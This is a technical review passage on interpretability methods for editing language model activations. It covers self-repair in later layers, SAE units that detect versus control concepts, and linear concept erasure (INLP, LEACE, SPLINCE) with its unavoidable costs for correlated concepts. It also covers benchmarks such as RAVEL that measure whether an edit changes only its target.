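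The strength an edit needs varies a lot between layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested SAE features at increasing strengths and measured the share that would have needed more than the maximum tested. In a 9-billion-parameter model, this share was 2.7% at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36. Part of the reason may be that activation vectors usually get longer in later layers, so an addition of fixed size changes them proportionally less.

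### Self-repair

Later layers can also offset a change. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge. The researchers replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and measured the change in the score of the token that the model originally ranked first. They compared the direct effect, when all other layers keep their normal outputs, with the total effect, when later layers can respond.

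The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, although one would expect damage to one layer to disrupt the layers that depend on it. After McGrath and colleagues replaced an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the leading token's score. Some late MLP layers, which process each token position separately, normally lower that score, and they lowered it less after the replacement. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the loss. The relationship between the direct effect and the compensation was close to linear, and at layer 23 of 32 a straight line explained 92% of the variance.

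*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends the finding from factual prompts to the kind of text that models are trained on, and from whole layers to individual attention heads. Self-repair occurred in many later layers of several models, but it was incomplete and noisy, and its size varied between heads. In the MLP layers, a small set of neurons produced much of the self-repair.

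It is tempting to think that the network detects damage and responds to it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for a simpler explanation, in which the later components oppose the earlier one all the time and removing it merely releases this opposition. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the margin between the right and the wrong answer. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal $\lambda$ in these core neurons, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through the midpoint of the pair ($\lambda = 0$) to its value on the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$). They found that the contribution of a later component $r$ to the margin was roughly

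$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component is a counterweight. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 to the margin in the unedited model and +3.9 after the core signal was reversed. Lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted at three edit strengths predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. If a component had switched on only after damage, its contribution would have stayed flat and then risen. They tested 81 components downstream of the core neurons and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights.

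On this account, self-repair is the spread formula with a negative coefficient. The weights also partly predict the coefficients. Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the direction the core neuron writes tended to have steeper slopes, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 depending on the model. But the formula is reliable only within the normal range, because the response levelled off when the signal went beyond full reversal. The evidence also comes mainly from one task, and the researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth, so the ratio of counterweights to other components may differ elsewhere.

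Setting a neuron to zero can also amplify or reverse its signal instead of removing it. If a core neuron has the value 1 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart, the midpoint is 2. Setting the neuron to 0 doubles its deviation from the midpoint on the true statement ($\lambda = 2$), and both doubles and reverses it on the false one ($\lambda = -2$). The same edit can thus strengthen the counterweights' opposition on one input and turn it into support on the other.

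Self-repair would make steering less effective and its side effects larger. If later layers undo 70% of a change to the target, we need 3.3 times the strength to get the full effect. Any side effect that the network does not repair grows by the same factor, so the shift of 1.5 in the earlier example becomes 5. This is an extrapolation from removing whole layers, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether features show the Hydra effect. Ivanov and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues that suggests features can show it, because "backup" SAE features became active when others were suppressed.

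Backup components are hard to find in the unedited network because they may contribute little there. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore removes a main circuit first, then looks for components that have become important. Predicting what a feature edit will change is hard for the same reason, since a feature that hardly matters before the edit may matter a great deal after it.

### Units that detect a concept and units that control it

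The role of later layers also explains why a unit that fires on a concept may be a poor way to produce it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored SAE units separately for detection and control. They converted each unit's decoder vector directly into token scores and listed the 20 tokens it promoted most. To get a unit's input score, they took the tokens that activate it most strongly and calculated the share that are on this list. Its output score measures how much more probable the listed tokens become after a neutral prompt when the unit is strengthened.

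They scored 100 random units from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Units in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores but near-zero output scores, and units in the last third showed the reverse. In between, both scores were low. Few units scored highly on both.

One unit in layer 8 fired on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Strengthening it moderately had no clear effect, and strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school". The unit apparently represents the word the model has just read, and later layers use it to predict what follows. A unit in layer 22 promoted "hair" without firing on that word. Strengthening it by a suitable amount made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair, but strengthening it too much made the model repeat "hair".

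Even the few units with high input and output scores often produced words that commonly appear with the intended word. For example, strengthening a unit for "contact" made the model repeatedly mention "lenses". Arad and colleagues measured how often such pairs occur together in web text compared with chance. Units with high input scores tended to produce words that accompany their top token, whatever their output score. Editing a unit that detects a concept can thus affect a correlated concept more than the target, because later layers have learned what usually comes next. The measurement covers only 100 to 200 word pairs per model, so it shows a tendency rather than a reliable rate.

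Choosing units by output score improves steering, but by less than the two- to threefold gain that Arad and colleagues report over earlier SAE results on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. Compared with their own unfiltered run, filtering raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 (86%) and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31 (21%). The filtered averages cover only the units that passed, and the method doesn't help with concepts that have no such unit. Prompting the model scored about 1.07 in both cases. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also concludes that activation statistics alone are a poor basis for choosing units. These results don't show that units with high output scores have fewer side effects, because the output score covers only the tokens a unit is supposed to promote.

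### Forecasting side effects from the dictionary

If side effects follow from overlap, we should be able to predict them without making the edit. Duan tested this on 300 SAE units in each of four models (GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B). For each unit, he added its decoder vector once, with $\alpha = 1$, to the last token of short Wikipedia passages. Some passages activated the unit strongly, some activated it weakly or not at all, and some were random. He recorded the changes in next-token scores and in a fixed set of SAE units one to four layers later.

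Duan measured two properties of each edit, stability and collateral. Stability is the average cosine between the change in token scores on one passage and the mean change over all passages. It equals 1 if the edit always pushes the scores in the same direction. Collateral is the average number of later units that change by more than 0.05. To compare units fairly, Duan also divided this number by the size of the change in token scores.

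The predictors can be computed without editing the unit. They describe the geometry of its encoder and decoder vectors, how it fires, how many other units fire with it, and how strongly its decoder vector directly affects token scores. One geometric predictor, crowding, is the average absolute cosine between the unit's decoder vector and those of its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Duan fitted a regression to four fifths of the units, predicted the rest, and repeated this until every unit had a prediction. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and measured values, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship. "All predictors" excludes how strongly a unit normally fires.

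| Model | Stability, all predictors | Collateral count, all predictors | Collateral count, geometry only | Strongest single predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.51 | Crowding, for collateral (0.47) |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.09 | Direct effect on token scores, for collateral (0.39) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.33 | Length of the encoder vector, for stability (0.35) |
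| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.54 | Direct effect on token scores, for collateral (0.46) |

Side effects are moderately predictable, but overlap is not a consistent guide to them. Crowding alone predicted the collateral count with a correlation of 0.43 in GPT-2-small, 0.17 in Gemma and −0.05 in Pythia. Statistics about which units fire together had correlations of 0.20 in GPT-2-small, 0.11 in Gemma and 0.19 in Pythia. The stability forecasts remained predictive after a correction for the size of the edit's effect and the unit's normal activation in GPT-2-small, Pythia and Llama, but not in Gemma.

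This is an indirect test of the first-order formula, because crowding measures overlap with neighbours in the same dictionary, while the formula uses overlap with the gradients of later features. Duan presents the formula only as motivation and does not compute those gradients. He also predicts only how many units will move, so the results don't show whether the affected units represent concepts correlated with the target. The count also includes changes that a correct edit should cause, such as a rise in the city feature after strengthening the bridge feature.

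The forecasts still helped somewhat in choosing units. Duan ranked units that were not used to fit the regression, then compared the groups with the best and worst predictions on new passages. In GPT-2-small, the best group had a stability of 0.61, against 0.54 for the worst, and 13% less collateral relative to the size of the effect. In Pythia, only the difference in stability was reliable. In Llama, only the collateral differed, and it was 26% lower in the best group. Gemma's best group had 4% less collateral, but its edits also had a slightly larger effect, which may explain part of the reduction. When Duan replaced Llama's SAEs with versions four times as wide, the regression still worked, but the main ranking no longer separated the groups reliably.

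The stability scores fit the idea that later layers make side effects depend on context. They were above 0.8 in Pythia, where only one layer follows the edit, and between 0.5 and 0.65 in GPT-2-small, where four follow. They were around 0.2 in Gemma and Llama, where 13 and 15 layers follow, so the same edit changed the token scores in very different directions on different passages. The models also differ in size, training and type of SAE, any of which could contribute.

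Duan's edits were much weaker than the edits people use to change what a model writes. In GPT-2-small, Pythia and Gemma, the average divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after the edit was about 0.007 or less, which is close to no change. A first-order approximation should work best at such strengths. Even so, when the strength was doubled in GPT-2-small, the difference in collateral between the best and worst groups was no longer significant, although the difference in stability remained.

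## Removing a concept and what is lost with it

The goal of erasure is that no probe of a given class predicts the concept better than a constant guess, which is a stricter goal than projecting out one direction. When no linear probe beats a constant guess, researchers call the concept linearly guarded.

### Repeated projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), which repeatedly projects activations until linear probes can no longer predict the concept. The first round trains a linear probe with weights $w$ and removes each activation's component along $w$. This projects the activations onto the probe's null space, the set of vectors whose dot product with $w$ is zero. The next round trains a new probe on the result and projects again. For a yes-or-no concept, each round removes one dimension.

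"Null It Out: Guarding Protected Attributes by Iterative Nullspace Projection" removes a concept in rounds, each of which trains a linear classifier to predict the concept and then projects out the direction the classifier uses. After 35 rounds on word vectors from GloVe, which gives every word one fixed vector, a linear probe's accuracy at separating words with male and female associations fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%, because the method guards only against linear probes.

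Another experiment erased race from a network that predicts whether a tweet is happy or sad, then retrained the network's last layer. Each dataset had equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, and equal numbers in African American English and Standard American English. The datasets differed only in how strongly sentiment was correlated with dialect.

| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | After erasure |
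|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 70% | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.67 |

Accuracy before erasure rises down the table, presumably because race helps to predict sentiment once the two are correlated. Removing race should return accuracy to about 0.76. In the last two rows it fell nine or ten points below that, so the projections had also removed information about sentiment, even though each round trained its probe on tweets with the same sentiment to prevent it from using sentiment to predict race.

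### Erasing with the least change

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* that a yes-or-no concept $z$ is linearly guarded if and only if the activation $h$ has the same average on inputs with the concept as on inputs without it, which is equivalent to $\mathrm{Cov}(h, z) = 0$.

If two groups have the same average activation and the loss is convex, as the usual training losses are, the best linear probe does no better than a constant prediction. A linear probe's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average activation, so both groups get the same average output. Variation around that average cannot reduce either group's expected loss.

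Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), meets this condition in one step. It whitens the activations, which means rescaling them so that every direction has variance one and no two are correlated. It then projects out the direction that covaries with the concept and reverses the whitening. For a yes-or-no concept and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the formula simplifies to

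$$r(h) = h - \frac{w\cdot(h-\mu)}{w\cdot d}\; d, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1} d$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation and $d$ is the difference in means. The vector $w$ is proportional to the weights of the least-squares probe. In the terms of Haufe and colleagues, LEACE reads the concept with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern. The difference in means after the edit is $d - d = 0$, as the condition requires.

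"Least change" means the smallest average squared distance between $h$ and $r(h)$. LEACE minimises this distance among all maps that meet the condition and consist of a linear transformation plus a constant. An ordinary projection along $d$ also meets the condition, but usually changes the activations more. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection guarded about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words.

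Erasure methods can differ greatly in how much damage they do. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech, with 18 classes, from single layers of the language model BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left a linear probe able to predict part of speech better than chance. When they erased part of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which also guarantees linear guardedness but ignores correlations between dimensions. Removing random subspaces of the same size had no measurable effect. Much of SAL's damage must therefore come from how it removes the concept, and someone who used only SAL would overestimate how much the model relies on part of speech.

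### The loss that correlation makes unavoidable

Even the best linear eraser has to damage a correlated concept. Suppose a layer stores two concepts on separate axes, so that $h = (z_1, z_2)$. Both have mean zero and variance one, and their correlation is $\rho$. We want to erase $z_1$, and we count it as erased when least-squares probes can't predict it, which requires the edited $h$ to have zero covariance with $z_1$.

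Apart from a constant, every output of a linear map has the form $a z_1 + b z_2$. Its covariance with $z_1$ is $a + b\rho$, which is zero only if $a = -\rho b$. Every permitted output is therefore a multiple of

$$z_2 - \rho z_1$$

This residual has variance $1 - \rho^2$, and its covariance with $z_2$ is also $1 - \rho^2$. The share of the second concept's variance that it explains is

$$\frac{(1-\rho^2)^2}{1-\rho^2} = 1 - \rho^2$$

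At a correlation of $\rho = 0.6$, erasing the first concept removes 36% of the second, whichever linear eraser we choose. The loss is 9% at $\rho = 0.3$ and 81% at $\rho = 0.9$.

We could instead delete only the first axis. This preserves the second concept, but the second concept still predicts $\rho^2 = 36\%$ of the variance of the first. Storing the concepts on separate axes doesn't prevent this, because correlated concepts predict each other wherever the layer stores them.

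LEACE produces $(0,\; z_2 - 0.6 z_1)$ here, with an average squared change of 1.36. The ordinary projection also keeps the residual $z_2 - 0.6 z_1$, but its average squared change is 1.53.

Similar losses occur when erasure must also defeat nonlinear probes. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as leaving no mutual information with the concept, which rules out every kind of dependence, and derives an upper bound on the information that can remain. In a simulation in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), one factor became gradually harder to recover from the erased activations as the concept became more dependent on it, while independent factors remained almost perfectly recoverable. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports smaller losses in more capable models, whose representations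 separate concepts better. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) proves that perfectly erasing a concept from an image generator is incompatible with perfectly preserving neighbouring concepts entangled with it.

### Erasure can introduce the concept it removes

A classifier that reads only the second axis ignores the concept $z_1$. After LEACE, it receives $z_2 - 0.6 z_1$. Its output no longer correlates with $z_1$ across the dataset, but it now changes with $z_1$ when $z_2$ is fixed.

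In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma demonstrated this problem with INLP. They first trained "clean" classifiers on data in which the unwanted concept never varied, so it could not help them predict the label. One classifier predicted whether a sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". A correct eraser should leave a clean classifier's accuracy unchanged.

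INLP reduced the contradiction classifier to random guessing at every nonzero level of correlation tested. On two sets of tweets, where the unwanted concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60% whenever the labels were correlated. On synthetic sentences, accuracy eventually fell to 50% even without correlation, and it fell faster when the correlation was higher. Researchers had used a drop in accuracy after INLP as evidence that a network relied on the erased concept, but these classifiers lost accuracy without relying on it.

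Kumar and colleagues attributed the damage to the probe. A max-margin probe maximises the distance between its decision boundary and the nearest examples. It can increase this distance by also using correlated task features, even when the concept's own features allow perfect accuracy. Suppose the probe in our example has weights $(1, 0.5)$. Projecting out this direction changes the second coordinate from $z_2$ to $0.8 z_2 - 0.4 z_1$, which mixes the concepts, and later rounds remove parts of the mixture.

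Stopping early doesn't solve this. In the synthetic data, when the two labels agreed in 80% of examples, INLP was stopped at the first drop in accuracy. Changing the unwanted concept in the text then changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before erasure. LEACE avoids the damage from repeated rounds, but the calculation above shows that it can fail the same test.

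### Protecting a second concept

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a condition to protect a chosen concept $y$. Their linear map $P$, which later papers call SPLINCE, has to satisfy

$$P\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, z) = 0, \qquad P\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, y) = \mathrm{Cov}(h, y)$$

and makes the least change that meets both conditions. This is possible as long as the two covariances do not point along the same line.

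In the worked example, SPLINCE returns

$$\frac{z_2 - 0.6 z_1}{0.64}\,(0.6,\; 1)$$

SPLINCE multiplies the residual by 1.56 to restore its covariance with the second concept. Rescaling doesn't change how much of that concept's variance the residual explains, which remains only 64%, and the average squared change rises from 1.36 to about 2.13. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if a linear classifier is retrained after erasure without a penalty on its weights, all projections that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions. SPLINCE can therefore help only if the later layers stay frozen or are retrained with such a penalty.

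They tested the frozen case by editing the last layer of three Llama models and comparing the probabilities of "he" and "she" after prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had two scores, one for its gender stereotype and one for factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress". They erased the first, and SPLINCE was meant to protect the second. The table gives the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a score rises by one unit, so a value of 1 means the score has no influence.

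| Model | Score | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| | Factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | Factual | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | Factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three erasers removed most of the stereotype's influence, and SPLINCE kept more of the factual influence than the others. But in both Llama 2 models, SPLINCE raised the factual influence well above its original level, which is itself a side effect. The magnification in the worked example may explain this increase. SPLINCE preserves a covariance, but the later computation can still respond differently.

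Holstege and colleagues used penalised retraining, varied how strongly gender predicted whether a biography described a professor, and tested on data without that correlation. SPLINCE's accuracy advantage over LEACE and SAL grew with the strength of the correlation in the training data. SPLINCE needs labels for the concept it protects, and it can distort other information more than LEACE does. Holstege and colleagues also report that it sometimes fails in middle layers, and they have no theory of when it should outperform LEACE.

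### Concepts that survive within groups

An erased concept can also remain visible among examples that share the second concept. Take the travel articles again, with the bridge in 10% of them, and use LEACE to erase the bridge. The component along the bridge direction becomes constant, and the component along the city direction takes four values:

| | Bridge | No bridge |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.55 | 1.05 |
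| No San Francisco | −0.45 | 0.05 |

The average value is 0.35 whether or not an article mentions the bridge, so the bridge is linearly guarded. But if we know that an article mentions San Francisco, we can tell from this value whether it also mentions the bridge. A nonlinear probe can distinguish all four values without being given the city as an input.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is general. The representation's overall covariance with the erased concept is the average covariance within the groups defined by the second concept, plus a term for the difference between those groups. If the concepts are correlated and a linear probe can still read the second, the between-group term is not zero, so the overall covariance can be zero only if some covariance remains within at least one group. SPLINCE cannot avoid this because it deliberately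 preserves the second concept.

In one study of chest X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept to erase was a chest tube. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After erasure with LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The erasure looks successful, however, because an attacker who looked for the tube in the edited activations did worse at detecting it than someone who knew only the diagnosis.

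Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, sets the covariance to zero within each group instead. In the travel articles, it keeps the city component exactly and replaces the bridge component with its best linear prediction from the city. This is essentially what we did by deleting the first axis, and it has the same drawback, because the bridge can still be predicted from the city. He and colleagues report that on the X-rays it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear probes had lost under LEACE, while leakage within the groups stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's.

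### Testing what the removed subspace contains

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) ask in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* whether a removed subspace contains all of one concept and nothing else. When the concept is correlated with other features, a correct subspace can fail the obvious test, which is to check that the rest of the activation carries no information about the concept.

In one example, 30% of a model's words are the plural "walk" and the other 70% are the singular "goes". If we remove exactly the direction for grammatical number, the remainder still carries all 0.88 bits of information about number, because the choice of verb still shows whether it is singular or plural. To remove that information, we would have to remove the verb as well.

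Guerner and colleagues break the correlation by combining the removed component from one context with the remainder from another, chosen independently. They then measure how the model's next-word probabilities depend on each part. This gives four ratios, each with an ideal value of 1:

- Erasure is the share of the information about the concept that is missing from the remainder.
- Encapsulation is the share that the removed component supplies by itself.
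- Containment is 1 minus the removed component's share of the other information about the next word.
- Stability is the share of that other information that the remainder keeps.

They applied the test to subspaces that LEACE had found.

| Concept and model | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English verb number, GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| English verb number, Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
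| French grammatical gender, French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

When Guerner and colleagues removed the direction for verb number, nearly all the other information remained, but the direction had supplied only about half the information about number. Across all the concepts they tested, including opinions in restaurant reviews, erasure averaged 0.64, encapsulation 0.50 and containment 0.77. The directions therefore missed some information about their concepts and carried some unrelated information. The researchers could not determine whether correlated training examples or nonlinear representation caused the shortfall.

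For the review concepts, erasure usually looked much worse when the correlation was left in place. In one case the ratio was 0.27 with the correlation and 0.74 after the parts were combined independently. Much of what appeared to remain of the concept was therefore information in correlated features. However, the model may never produce the independently combined activations, so the ratios also depend on how it responds to unfamiliar inputs.

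## Measuring whether an edit changes only its target

An edit can succeed on its target and still change a dozen other concepts, so we need to measure many concepts after each edit. An effect matrix records the results. Each row is an edited feature, each column is a measured concept, and the entry $S_{ij}$ is the change in concept $j$ after an edit to the feature for concept $i$. Here is an invented example, with changes in log-odds:

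| Edited feature | Bridge | San Francisco | Tourism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| San Francisco | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Tourism | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, summarise such a matrix with two ratios. Selectivity compares the target's change with the other changes in its row, and independence compares it with the other changes in its column:

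$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j\neq i}|S_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j\neq i}|S_{ji}|}$$

The bridge row has changes of 4, 1 and 1, so its selectivity is $4/(1+1) = 2$. The San Francisco feature is the most selective of the three, at 4, but the San Francisco concept is the least independent, at $4/(1+3) = 1$. Editing the tourism feature changes the San Francisco concept almost as much as editing the San Francisco feature does. High selectivity matters when editing the city concept, and high independence matters when keeping it fixed while editing other things.

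Both ratios can exceed 1 because the denominator excludes the target's own entry. They also depend on how many concepts we measure. If we added four concepts to the table and the bridge edit changed each by 1, its selectivity would fall from 2 to 0.67, even though the edit would be the same. Scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same list of concepts.

### Features that look separate but do not steer separately

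Mueller and colleagues, whose study appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, wanted text in which they knew every relevant concept. They wrote a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for building sentences that each have a probability, and used it to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence has labels for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The event was explained in the recent report" is labeled passive, past, neutral and news.

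They controlled the correlation between two of these labels, such as science and positive sentiment, by repeating sentences that had both. They did this only in the data for training SAEs and probes. The two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, stayed frozen, so the correlation could distort the estimated features but not change how the models represented or used the concepts.

The first tests involved no edits. For each concept value, Mueller and colleagues found the SAE unit whose activation correlated best with it. They also trained classifiers on the SAE units and measured how much each unit contributed to predicting each concept. Most units were informative about only one concept, and simple classifiers could recover every concept almost perfectly. The main weakness was that each concept was spread over many units, and classifiers generally needed about ten of them before performance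 levelled off. Probes identified the concepts better than any SAE did, at least up to a correlation of 0.9.

These results suggest that editing a single unit should have a weak effect on its target concept and little effect on others, as Mueller and colleagues predicted. To test this, they clamped the best-correlated unit for each concept value to five times its highest activation in the training data, and added back the reconstruction error. They then used probes on the final layer to measure how every concept changed. The table gives the mean selectivity over all features, with the value for the most selective feature in brackets. A Top-K SAE keeps only a fixed number of the most active units, and a sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) trains on the differences between pairs of activations.

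| SAE | Correlation in SAE training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

The edits raised their targets, but mean selectivity was only 0.25 to 0.84, and mean independence was similar, at 0.23 to 0.76. These numbers make the edits look slightly worse than they are, because the denominator sums over seven to nine values of other concepts and counts a shift in tense twice, once for past and once for present. At a selectivity of 0.25, the average value of another concept moves about half as much as the target, so the edit hardly isolates its target. At 0.84, it moves about 15% as much, which might be acceptable for some purposes.

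Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered mean selectivity in two of the six comparisons and raised it in four. This test is insensitive because only one pair of values was correlated, while the mean covers all the features. But side effects were already widespread at 0.1, so correlated examples cannot explain most of them. The rest must come from the language models, whose training text contained uncontrolled correlations, or from using a single unit for a concept spread over ten.

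Mueller and colleagues first chose units that detect a concept, but Arad and colleagues had shown that different units control it. Mueller's group therefore repeated the experiment with the units that had the greatest estimated influence on the final-layer probes. The effects were much larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower.

They also asked whether the side effects came from interactions between features. Two features interact if editing one changes how much the other does. Without interactions, the effect of editing both at once is the sum of their separate effects:

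$$\Delta_i(\text{both}) = \Delta_i(\text{first}) + \Delta_i(\text{second})$$

If one edit raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2 and another raises them by 1, the two together should raise them by 3. Mueller and colleagues tested this at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation. The predicted changes matched the measured ones with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00 in every case. The effects of two features can therefore add up even when each feature changes several concepts.

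This agreement is nearly automatic for the SSAEs. Mueller and colleagues trained them on the final layer, which is also the input to the linear probes, and the effects of separate edits to an activation add up in a linear probe's output. The result is more informative for the ReLU and Top-K SAEs, which they trained on the middle layer. Thresholds and self-repair in the later layers could have made the edits interact, but hardly any interactions appeared.

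### What a probe can miss

A probe on the final layer measures an internal state, which usually but not always matches what the model writes. An edit may move the activation in a direction that raises the probe's output but has little effect on the next token. An edit can also change the text in a way that no probe was trained to detect. For example, if formality is not one of four labelled concepts, an edit that makes every sentence more formal could still get a perfect selectivity score.

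Strong edits create a further problem because probes are trained on ordinary activations. This training does little to constrain a probe's weights along directions in which those activations barely vary. An edit to five times a unit's normal maximum may push the activation far in such a direction, and the probe's log-odds then rise or fall linearly whether or not the text still expresses anything. Mueller and colleagues checked that each probe performed at chance on the concepts it was not meant to detect. This rules out a probe that confuses science with positive sentiment in normal text, but it does not show how the probe behaves on steered activations.

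Averaging can also hide side effects. If an edit raises the log-odds of past tense by 2 in half the sentences and lowers them by 2 in the other half, the mean change is zero. Reporting the mean absolute change per sentence alongside the mean helps reveal such effects.

Measuring the generated text avoids some of these problems, but only if the prompts are suitable. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), which builds an effect matrix with 67 measured behaviours, notes that a side effect is visible only when the affected behaviour has a chance to appear. For example, an edit that makes a model refuse more requests will look harmless if every test prompt asks for a recipe.

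### Moving Paris to Japan

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that measures a model's output after an edit, using facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations. Suppose we want to change the country the model assigns to Paris from France to Japan and keep everything else about the city the same, an example from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). We run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and save the value of the country feature at "Tokyo". We then run it on a prompt about Paris, replace the value of the same feature at "Paris" with the saved one, and let the model continue. This is called an interchange intervention. Because the new value comes from a real input, it stays within the feature's normal range, although its combination with the rest of the Paris activation may still be unusual.

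Two scores summarise the results. The cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute takes the new value, so that the model completes a question about the country of Paris with "Japan". The isolation score is the share in which other attributes keep their old values, so that "People in Paris speak" still leads to "French". The combined score is their average:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac12\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

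The average can mislead. An edit that does nothing has an isolation score of 1, since the benchmark uses prompts that the model already answers correctly, and a cause score of 0 whenever the two cities have different values. It therefore gets 50%. Here are some of the results for Llama 2 7B, which Huang and colleagues report separately for entities and for prompt wordings that the method had not seen in training:

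| What the edit replaces | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Selected SAE units | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| A subspace trained to change the target (DAS) | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| A subspace trained to change only the target (MDAS) | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The SAE scores slightly lower than doing nothing. This may be partly because the test inserts the SAE's reconstruction without adding back its error, and that alone can disturb the other attributes. Reporting the cause and isolation scores separately would make such cases easier to recognise.

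The last two rows show what happens when a method includes side effects in its training objective. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a subspace such that swapping its contents makes the model give the new value of the target attribute. The multi-task version, MDAS, adds a term for every other attribute $k$:

$$L = L_{\text{cause}} + \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq i} L_{\text{iso},k}$$

Here $K$ is the number of attributes, and each isolation term penalises the edit if the answer about attribute $k$ changes. Adding these terms raised the combined score by 3.6 points on new entities and 8.3 points on new prompts. MDAS did this with a subspace of about 4% of the layer's dimensions. Larger subspaces generally changed the target more often but isolated it less well.

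Some attributes were still hard to separate. MDAS could separate a city's language from its continent, but not its country from its language or its latitude from its longitude. All five methods that trained on labelled data had difficulty with the same pairs. Separation also depended on the layer. For the country attribute, the isolation score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

An imperfect isolation score does not always mean the edit is faulty, because the benchmark counts every change in another attribute as an error, including changes that follow from the new fact. If an edit places Paris in Japan, a model that reasons consistently should also output Asia as its continent. A perfect isolation score for the country feature requires the model to place Paris in both Japan and Europe.

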